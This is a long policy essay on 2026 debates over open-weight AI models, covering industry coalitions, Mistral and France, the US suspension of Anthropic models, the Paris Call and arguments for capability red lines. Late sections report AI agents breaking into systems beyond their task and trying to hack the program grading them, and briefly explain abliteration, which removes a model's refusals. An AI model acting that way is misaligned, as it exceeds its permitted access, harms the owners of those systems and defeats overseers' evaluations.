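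They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Closed models can suffer breaches, misuse and faults that outsiders cannot detect, and each failure does more damage if much of the economy depends on the same few providers. This argument is right about outages, because thousands of downloaded copies will not all stop when one company goes bankrupt or receives a government order. It is less persuasive about hidden faults, because businesses that run copies of the same open-weight model share its faults. Outsiders are more likely to find a fault when they can examine the weights, but each business must then install the correction itself. A greater variety of models would protect businesses better against a common fault than more copies of one model.

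### What the signatories oppose

The signatories ask for less than their arguments might suggest. They want American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that stifle competition or drive innovation abroad, but they do not say when a restriction would stop being premature. They oppose a ban on open weights and sweeping restrictions on distillation, but accept targeted legal measures against people who unlawfully extract value from closed models.

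They take no position on mandatory tests before release, a developer's liability for derivative models, or a ban on a single capability that applies to open and closed models alike. They also do not mention international agreements. A company could sign this letter and support the pathogen clause without contradicting itself.

However, the signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, this would rule out every capability prohibition, because such rules apply before anyone has been harmed. On a looser reading, a convincing laboratory test could demonstrate the harm in advance. With so many signatories, some probably meant it strictly and others loosely.

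### Who signed and who did not

Nvidia's letter had 25 signatories on 24 July. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* reported nearly 150 by 29 July, and Willison counted 235 on 2 August. The version on Microsoft's website listed more than 270 on 3 August. Several signatories are European, including Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Nokia. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose open-weight models had prompted much of the debate, are not on the list.

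Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend after its publication, Axios reports, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined. Signing required little of the two companies, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish weights and both could go on selling access to their best models. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms, but the letter's wording on distillation was loose enough for OpenAI to defend the practice in general and still call DeepSeek's conduct unlawful.

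Their signatures are evidence against Sacks's claim that OpenAI wanted the government to eliminate open-source competition. They do not show that either company would oppose a ban on models that help people make pathogens. Anthropic's absence from the letter is only weak evidence that it wanted open weights banned, since Amodei denied wanting this three days after the letter appeared.

A petition by employees of the signatory companies is another sign that the letter settles little. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace frontier AI deliberately. By Willison's count, 1,324 people had signed by 2 August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Some may have disagreed with their employers about the letter, but it is possible to support both requests.

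### The commercial interests behind the coalition

Most of the signatories stand to gain if open-weight models remain legal and plentiful.

| Signatories | Main business | What they gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Chips | More companies that run their own models and need chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI | Cloud computing and hosting | Models to rent out that other companies paid to train |
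| Uber, DoorDash, Spotify | Consumer services | Cheaper models and a stronger position against suppliers |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Investment in startups | Lower costs for the companies they fund |
| Meta | Advertising | Pressure on the prices of rivals that depend on selling access |

Hindustan Times points out that many small builders need Nvidia's chips everywhere, whereas a few closed labs need them in only a few places. Meta's interest is easy to overlook in Zuckerberg's account. According to PPC Land, his August essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never mentions advertising, which had earned Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

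These interests do not make the arguments wrong. Nvidia profits if open weights attract more builders, but whether they do depends on prices and customers, which anyone can examine without trusting Huang. Anthropic has interests too. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic's preferred remedies (chip controls, mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on distillation) favour companies that already own the computing power. If a commercial motive were enough to dismiss an argument, both sides' arguments would have to be dismissed.

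Sometimes a company's commercial interest even supports its argument. DoorDash and Spotify do not sell models, so their signatures are some evidence that open weights save customers money. People who distrust a company can also agree with it. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote a critic who thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. The same critic considers shared access to open-source AI important for protection against hacking.

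A company's interests matter more when it asks the public to take its word. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open showed strong safeguards in the company's own tests, and Meta had a reason to want that result. Outsiders can download the model and test it themselves, including after someone has tried to remove its refusals, but they cannot do the same with Muse Wonder.

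## Mistral and the French government

French opposition to capability limits begins with politicians' fear that if only American labs can offer the strongest models, Washington will decide who in France may use them. Meta does not share this worry, because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic under the same government. The French politicians see Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 that became known for its open-weight models, as the alternative. France has since argued for lighter rules on models, then for better access to American ones. In November 2026 it sponsored an international safety declaration that Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed.

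### The joint paper of November 2023

France's first big dispute about regulating models came during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In the last weeks of bargaining, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies of any size could choose whether to sign a code, but that the code would bind those that signed. There would be no sanctions at first. Developers would also have to write model cards, which give outsiders basic information about a model.

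The three governments argued on principle that the Act should regulate applications, because the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology, as quoted by TechInformed. Taken literally, that principle rules out every capability prohibition, including the hypothetical clause on pathogens. Developer B would describe its model in a model card, and the law would deal with whoever misused it. This approach is sensible for software that screens job applicants, because a regulator can find the employer who chose to install it. It is poorly suited to a pandemic pathogen, because the person misusing the model is hiding and the authorities may learn of the misuse only when people fall ill.

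OpenAI would have had the same freedom as Mistral under the paper's proposals, so the paper was not a defence of open weights in particular. The governments did not rule out binding rules in the future. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that they objected to "untested norms" and proposed the codes for an interim period.

Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022 and later an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, warned in 2023 that the Act could kill the company. His stake made the warning easy to discount, but Mistral was only months old, and any lab that young, open or closed, would have had good reason to fear the cost of compliance.

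The compromise of December 2023 gave France part of what it wanted. It kept binding duties for developers of general-purpose models but exempted many open-weight developers from some of the paperwork. Two months later, Mistral released its strongest model, Mistral Large, through its own service and Microsoft's cloud without publishing the weights. Like Meta, it has published the weights of some models and withheld others. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* mentions Mistral's claim that one of its newer open-weight models, Le Chonk, is the best outside China.

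The French government was still playing down the dangers when it hosted an international AI summit in February 2025. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, calls the summit a setback for managing AI risk. Companies had promised at the previous summit, in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the French programme left no room to check whether they had. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The US and Britain did not sign.

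### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

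CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Its other models stayed available. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

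Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reports this and adds that Anthropic had offered Indian companies early access to Mythos only days before the order. Outsiders could not tell how much the feud, rather than a real danger, had motivated the order.

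The US government first let more than 100 trusted companies and institutions regain access to Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls completely, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence and that it had taken steps with the government to address the risks.

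The G7 summit in Evian, France, began three days after the shutdown. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT. He said he had forcefully urged the US not to keep the best AI to itself. France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

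Macron also said that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes, so he was not asking for unrestricted access. Open weights make that aim hard to achieve, because the Russian security services can download a model that Mistral publishes for French hospitals as easily as the hospitals can. A closed model shared among allies would serve the aim better.

Leaders at Evian discussed such an arrangement, a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies outside the US use advanced American models, mainly to improve their defences against cyberattacks. Japan Today reported that Macron expected progress within weeks and thought the scheme was in Washington's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, agreed that both sides would gain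 if Europeans used the best models, but she also praised the US for making AI companies act responsibly. The scheme would have restored access but left Washington in control of it, able to drop a partner as abruptly as it had cut off everyone in June.

The suspension became the main European example in arguments for sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. Until then, an overnight cut-off had been mostly a hypothetical danger. The supplier obeyed its own government at a few hours' notice, and America's allies lost the models along with everyone else. If French companies had been running an open-weight model of similar quality, the directive would not have affected their copies.

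The example supports public investment in European models better than it supports the case against capability prohibitions. In June the US government acted alone, explained little, and excluded people by nationality. An international red line would apply to what a model can do, and France would help write it. Someone who disliked the secrecy and haste of the June decision might reasonably prefer a treaty. No government could have taken the same precaution with a Mistral model that had already been published.

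### Mensch on his rivals' negligence

In September 2026, Amodei and others called for slower progress at the frontier. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told CNBC on 29 September that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission earlier that month, and that Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had got into three organisations' real systems during tests. Mensch said that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, so companies need systems to contain them. Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor their agents.

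He had earlier accused American rivals of marketing fear, which suggests the danger is smaller than they claim. His new charge of negligence implies a real danger that someone should have prevented. Both charges can be true, since a company can overstate a distant catastrophe while being careless with the agents it runs today. But negligence is a strange argument against regulation, because preventing it is one of the main purposes of safety rules.

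Mensch's remedy also works mainly for customers, such as a bank that hires Mistral and wants its agents monitored. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it does not want monitoring.

Mistral has no plans to slow down. Mensch considers the American lead "not extremely large" and expects his next generation of models to narrow it "very significantly". Mistral therefore has an obvious commercial reason to oppose a pause, even one that applied to everyone, but this does not make Mensch wrong about the effect. If governments froze capabilities at today's levels, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models that Mistral was forbidden to match. The pathogen clause would not have that effect in most markets, since a company does not need a dangerous virology assistant to compete in programming or translation.

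People in Washington were making similar complaints about motives. David Sacks told technology companies to stop pretending they wanted to slow down for purely altruistic reasons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. The resemblance is partial, because Sacks wants America to stay ahead, while Mensch wants Europe to catch up.

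### Whether other countries' open models are enough

Mensch set out his own programme on 15 October in a LinkedIn essay called "Build or surrender". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the essay. Mensch also made the same case in a column for Le Monde. He was answering Europeans who would leave frontier models to the US and China and concentrate on applications, where Europe has industrial data and expertise. They believe that "open models created by others will suffice" for everything else. Mensch calls this a fundamental error.

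In his view, they have drawn the wrong lesson from the internet, which relied on open protocols that nobody owned. He argues that the owner of a closed AI model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions remain available. The owner can also cut off access without notice, and he cited the events of June as an example. He wrote that access came back, but that Europeans had no part in the decision: "Nobody asked our opinion." By his figures, Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. If Europe gives up on frontier models, he expects it to pay trillions for "second tier export versions".

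Most of these reasons concern closed models, although the people he was answering planned to rely on open ones. A French company that has downloaded an American or Chinese model does not face a sudden cut-off, but it still depends on the developer for newer models. The developer may keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark, and leave the company with an ageing copy. The developer also chooses what to publish and when, so Europeans may get only "leftovers", as Mensch put it on a talk show five days after the essay.

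This argument supports the general case for open weights less than it appears to. If a country that downloads a foreign model is still dependent, open weights are only a partial remedy, and France most needs a frontier developer of its own. Mistral could be that developer even with a closed model. That might satisfy the French government, but a company in Warsaw or Dakar would only have replaced an American supplier with a French one. Published weights would protect that company better, because it could keep its copy even if Mistral or the French government changed its mind.

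Europeans disagree about whether the independence is worth the cost. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, supports Mensch because he expects much of the value of AI to go to the models' owners. Von der Leyen and the head of the legal software company Legora think Europe has more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. ITPro cites research commissioned by CCIA Europe that put the cost of the EU's plans for sovereign AI at €115 billion over ten years, about six times the EU's own upper estimate. CCIA Europe is a trade body whose members are mainly American companies, so it has a reason to favour a high figure. Mistral has an opposing interest, since investors valued it at €21 billion in September and it plans to raise more capital and expand its computing capacity sixfold within a year.

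### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers, in person at the Élysée Palace or by video. Mensch, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei took part. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration.

Six countries signed at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed alongside Mistral and Hugging Face. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent attended for the United States, but that his government, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

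The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They agreed to publish results that are not sensitive. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and, where appropriate, to support testing by independent evaluators. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. An open-weight developer can do its share of this work before it releases a model.

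Two passages deal with the problem of lost control. Developers must have mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Developer B could comply by being able to switch off its own machines, and would have no duty to shut down copies on other people's machines. The amended California bill SB 1047 limited developers' duties similarly.

The other passage is the most direct statement on open weights. Developers "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove or circumvent safeguards, including by abliteration, which alters a model's weights to suppress its refusals. They also consider it important to reduce this danger without losing what open-weight models contribute to research, innovation and safety. Mistral and Hugging Face therefore admitted that removed safeguards are a danger, and Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that open weights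 have benefits worth preserving. But the passage does not assign anyone the task of reducing the risk, and it leaves open what should happen when the two aims conflict. If B's model becomes dangerous as soon as C removes its refusals, a government could cite the acknowledged risk to stop the release, and B could cite the benefits to defend it.

The Call contains no capability threshold and forbids no model. Stanciuc notes the absence of shared risk limits, and CeSIA, one of the organisations behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, complained that the text was too weak. Mistral's signature is therefore little evidence of how the company would respond to the pathogen clause. The Call comes closest to a limit in its commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. An authority could put a capability limit into such a standard, and a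 signatory that refused to follow it would break its commitment, though the Call provides no penalty.

Governments also recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. Open-weight developers have been asking for that certainty, but they may not like the rules that provide it. The Call bases responsibility on each actor's "role" in the AI ecosystem, which could mean that C alone is responsible for its changes or that B shares responsibility for making them possible.

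In his post about the meeting, reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron wrote that AI brings real risks to collective security and that one of the three priorities was to hold model developers accountable. In 2023, his government had located the risk in applications. France now treats models themselves as a legitimate subject of safety policy, though Macron has not endorsed a ban on any particular capability.

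In Barbados, he later proposed making the Call's principles a condition of market access. This would pressure companies that sell AI in Europe, including those that have not signed, but it would have little effect on someone like C, who gives away a modified model under a new name and has no sales to lose.

### Macron's call for investment

On 1 December, Macron urged Europe to "go faster, invest more and work together" in a post that ABC Color's *Macron afirma que Europa debe movilizar sus recursos* (2026) quoted in Spanish. He added that there would be no mass adoption of AI without trust, so in his view safety helps the industry to grow.

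The next day Macron met the heads of eight large European companies, including Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. Macron said that Europeans could win the race against the United States and China and wanted to win it, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Von der Leyen, who had been more willing than Mensch to rely on foreign models, observed that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year and concluded that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous.

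At a conference in Paris on 3 December, Macron asked for European public funding on the scale of American and Chinese funding. If Europe wants a frontier model, he said, "it will be Mistral AI", according to ABC Color's *Macron pide a líderes europeos "más fondos públicos" a la IA* (2026). A closed Mistral model would meet this goal just as well as an open-weight one.

He also admitted that progress is very difficult without Nvidia's chips and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) describes his plan to sign long-term contracts with such suppliers and persuade them to build in France. Until that plan succeeds, an American restriction on chip exports could hold Mistral back whether or not it publishes its weights. The effect would be felt more slowly than that of the June shutdown,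 because chips already in French data centres would keep working.

Macron can pursue both policies as long as safety means testing, disclosure and incident reports, since Mistral can do these things while it grows. The policies would conflict if states agreed to halt frontier development or to cap general capability near the present American level, because France would then have to give up the model it is trying to fund. A narrow ban on help with pandemic pathogens would be much easier for France to accept. It would mainly affect Mistral if the company built a model with deep knowledge of biology and could not prevent users from removing its refusals once the weights were public. Mistral might then have to remove some of that knowledge or keep the weights private. Macron's term ends in May 2027, so his successor may have to decide whether France could accept that.

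## Why supporters of red lines want them to cover open weights

If a ban on help with pandemic pathogens led Mistral to keep a biology model private, supporters of red lines could reasonably say the ban had worked. Campaigners and scientists, such as the organisers of the Global Call, want prohibitions that would also stop closed labs. Closed labs, especially Anthropic, would rather have compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. Both groups would apply their rules to open-weight models, for much the same reasons.

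### A release that nobody can undo

In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei wrote that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very difficult to put safeguards on them or monitor their use, and because the developer cannot withdraw them. The inability to withdraw them matters most, because it makes any mistake made before release permanent.

Suppose a safety test misses one dangerous model in a hundred, and developers A and B each release a model it missed. A runs its model as a hosted service, notices suspicious requests after three weeks and withdraws it. B has published its model's weights and cannot see users' requests, so it may learn of the danger only from the news, and by then it cannot recall the copies. The test was equally accurate for both developers, but its failure does far more damage in B's case. Supporters conclude that a developer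 should need stronger evidence of safety to publish weights than to launch a service it can switch off.

A government can also wrongly block B's model or wrongly allow its release. If it blocks the model, B can still publish six months later, and the public has lost six months of use. No later decision can reverse a mistaken release. This is a good reason for caution when the possible harm is a pandemic, but for spam or cheating in exams, six months of lost research and business could easily do more harm than the misuse.

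Permanence matters less if somebody else is about to publish an equally capable model. Stopping B in the autumn achieves little if a rival in another country releases the same capability in the spring, which is one reason supporters want an international rule. Even a short delay could help software companies fix flaws. It would help much less against a new virus. Amodei expects defence to take several years in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He therefore rejects the July industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

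### Exempting open weights

Exempting open-weight models would let legislators avoid the dispute, but a developer whose model broke the pathogen clause could then make the model lawful by putting its weights online. The only legal way to distribute such a model would be the hardest to control, because anyone could use the weights without filters.

Few closed labs would release their weights to gain the exemption, because they would be giving away what they sell. The exemption would be more useful to a company that earns its money elsewhere, or to a government that funds a model for strategic reasons. It would be most useful to someone like C, who publishes a modified copy anonymously and has no business to protect.

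Exempting *weaker* models avoids this problem, since a developer cannot make a powerful model weak by publishing it. But Mowshowitz complains in thezvi that some opponents still accuse a bill of trying to kill open source after hearing that in practice it would restrict only the closed frontier labs.

### A heavier burden where control is weaker

Supporters answer the charge of unfairness by pointing to a law that judges a model by the help a stranger can get from it. An open-weight model with a prohibited capability would fail because strangers can remove its refusals. A closed model with the same capability would also fail if thieves stole its weights and posted them online. The open-weight model would pass if its developer found a safeguard that users could not remove, which researchers are trying to develop. The law is stricter with developers that have less control over misuse, and in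 that sense it follows the risk without favouring particular firms.

This is a good answer to the complaint that such a law discriminates, but it does not address the worry about concentration. A fire regulation can be justified and still close all but the largest hotels in a town. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports how Sacks summarised the disagreement in August. He said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Both dangers can be real. B's lack of control is a reason to fear what thousands of strangers might do, but not a reason to trust the few companies that would still have the technology.

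Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thinks people exaggerate the danger to competition. He points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he accepts that big chains probably find compliance easier. His example shows that safety rules need not destroy a market. However, opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a frontier model. A capability prohibition might also stop some developers from publishing their weights, which is how they compete, whereas food safety rules don't forbid what lets small restaurants compete.

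### Russell's answer to the companies

One way to reduce the advantage of closed labs is to stop them too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took this position at the launch of the Global Call, which his research centre helped to lead. The news report *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* quotes him as saying that companies could obey red lines "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Russell compared its developers to builders of nuclear power stations, who needed some idea of how to prevent an explosion before they built a station.

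Under such a rule, A's filters and account checks would not exempt it, because A could not build the system at all. OpenAI and Meta would both have to stop. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the argument about control does, at least while the prohibition lasts. Once companies could apply to build AGI, they would have to show that their systems were safe. A closed lab could cite its monitoring and its ability to switch the system off, so it might regain its advantage.

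Russell's answer also fits a prohibition on systems that nobody can control better than it fits the pathogen clause. That clause could apply to a model far less capable than AGI, so a developer could hold back from AGI and still break the clause.

Another objection is that waiting would delay AI's benefits. Russell denied that red lines would hold back the economy and called it "nonsense" that people must accept dangerous AGI to get medical diagnosis. He is right about specialised tools, such as a program that reads X-rays, but his reply is less reassuring for companies like Mistral, whose plans depend on building ever more general models. Amodei disagrees with Russell about stopping. He wrote in November that halting or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first.

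In 2023, Russell proposed penalties for crossing red lines on behaviour such as self-replication or hacking into other people's computers. According to Fortune (2023), he wanted the offending system taken off the market immediately and its developer fined 10% of annual revenue. Both penalties are serious threats to a closed lab. The fine would also hurt Meta, since 10% of its advertising revenue is an enormous sum. But no order can remove every copy of a published model, and C has little or no revenue to fine. These penalties would deter large companies, open or closed, but do little about the anonymous people who modify their models.

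### The wording of the Global Call's examples

The Global Call for AI Red Lines' organisers do not say how their example lines would apply to open weights. The examples on their website would affect closed labs very differently depending on the activity each one prohibits.

| Danger | What the example would prohibit | Would it cover a model that a closed lab never releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | No |
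| Weapons of mass destruction | Deployment of systems that help to develop them | Only if internal use counts as deployment |
| Self-replication | Development and deployment of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation | Yes |
| Loss of control | Development of systems that people cannot immediately shut down | Yes |

Under the first example, a closed lab could sell a powerful hacking agent to approved customers, much as Anthropic restricted Mythos to security partners, but an open-weight developer could not publish the same agent. The prohibitions in the last two examples start during development, so keeping the weights private is not enough to comply.

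The organisers deliberately left specific lines out of the Call. One of them later explained that even the core team was unsure about the wording, and that some versions might have done more harm than good. The same organiser told critics who saw no clear thresholds in the examples that a threshold could be somewhat arbitrary and still useful, like the accident rate that regulators tolerate for aircraft. A technical body could set the thresholds and revise them as the science improved.

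Revisable thresholds make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but they are hard on open-weight developers. If the treaty body lowers a threshold, a closed lab can adjust its service, but an open-weight developer can't change the models it has already released. A treaty could protect open-weight developers by applying each revision only to later releases. The public would then have to live with the models already in circulation, as it would in practice anyway.

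The organisers also want to build on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires it to stop developing a model with critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. These frameworks are an obvious starting point because they already contain thresholds. Yet all three companies keep their strongest models closed, so Mistral could fairly complain that the treaty's first draft came from its competitors. For enforcement, the organisers suggest that governments license and audit advanced systems, and that an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate verify compliance. Brooks had named licensing as one of the rules that favour whoever has custody of a model.

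### Amodei's July post on testing

In his July post, Amodei mainly replied to people who accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He wrote that it hardly mattered for this whether the weights were public, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services.

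His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. Here he thought open weights might well increase the risk, but that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because terrorists are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

He proposed three measures instead:

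- The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China cannot overtake American models without American chips.
- Governments should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he says can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

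The first two measures do not mention how a developer releases its models, but they would still slow Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports critics' reply that chip controls mainly help China's chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate technique.

The third measure is closest to a red line. Amodei wants the answer to whether open models are riskier to "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Testing is a fair way to judge what a model can do and how easily someone can strip its refusals, but it cannot settle how much extra safety a permanent release should require, which is a political judgement. Amodei also does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If it must stay off the market until it passes, compulsory testing is in effect a capability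 prohibition. A could add a filter to its service and apply again, but B would have to change the model itself or keep it private.

He added that testing would only work if it were global, so China would need to take part. He thought this might be possible, at least for AI-assisted biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. Anthropic and the campaigners want something similar on that narrow point.

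### Open release in the September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The essay never uses the words "open weights", as Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* points out, but it still has consequences for open release. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, which resembles the pathogen clause, to a full pause.

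Limits on speed could help open-weight developers. In an August post on X, archived by The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would prefer to restrain only the very best models, which would hurt the frontier labs' business and help challengers, "including open-weights!" This is a serious answer to Mensch's fear of a freeze that locks in the American lead, but it works only while the challengers are behind. If the closed labs slow down and the others do not, an open-weight model will eventually reach the frontier. Governments would then have to extend the limits to it or accept that nobody can recall the world's most capable model.

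States might enforce a red line mostly against open releases, even if its wording covered everyone, because anyone can download and test published weights. The New Indian Express recalls that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A closed lab's internal models are similarly hard to check from outside.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, because they would be inside the closed labs. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were only unfavourable. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that by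 December the labs had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

### The dispute over motives

Anthropic would gain if governments restricted its free competitors. It was also preparing to go public when Amodei published the September essay, and Infobae, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that it sought a valuation of $2 trillion. Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* claimed that Amodei would put open-source models in "software jail". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run Global Times alleged an attempt to hold the country back through "regulatory monopolies".

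Some of the evidence against Anthropic is hearsay. The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks replied that Amodei had not denied it himself.

The company's public positions are better evidence, but they are mixed. Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, although a ban would have protected Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors. He also supported chip controls and action on distillation, which would weaken the same competitors. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already said that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should do more, so Kimi K3 cannot have been the original reason for the company's interest in regulation.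 The timing does not rule out a commercial motive, since Chinese open-weight models were competing with Anthropic long before K3.

The Decoder wrote in July that OpenAI was "said to still be lobbying against open weights" despite having signed the industry letter. The claim is plausible because OpenAI sells access to closed models, but the article names no witness, official or document, so on that evidence it is a rumour.

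On the day of the September essay, the blogger Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asked Amodei to prove his sincerity by supporting a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offered to the public. Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on its release date. Gold argued that this would really slow the industry down, and it probably would reduce the reward for building stronger models. But it would also make every mistaken release permanent, so Amodei could refuse for the safety reasons he had already given, and his refusal would be weak evidence about his motives.

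The case for covering open weights does not depend on Anthropic's honesty. Russell does not sell AI models, and Anthropic would lose its main business under his version of the rule.

### Breaches by closed labs' models

The best-known accidents of 2026 involved closed labs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

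Defenders of open weights say these incidents show that keeping weights private does not make a company careful, as Mensch argued when he made his charge of negligence. This is a strong argument against any rule that treats closed models as safe by default. Calls that summer to restrict open-weight models followed Kimi K3's strong performance, not a comparable accident with a published model.

Supporters of red lines can reply that OpenAI was at least able to respond, by pausing part of its training for two weeks and tightening its test environments. It acted too late to protect Hugging Face, but it was able to limit what happened next. If thousands of people had been running the same agents on their own machines, no company could have stopped them all.

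The July attack took place during an internal evaluation, so a prohibition on releasing dangerous models would not have prevented it. A prohibition on developing systems that their makers cannot control might have, and would have applied to OpenAI first. Many people inside the closed labs now accept some form of restraint on development, and Willison lists Amodei among the signatories of the July petition on pacing frontier AI.

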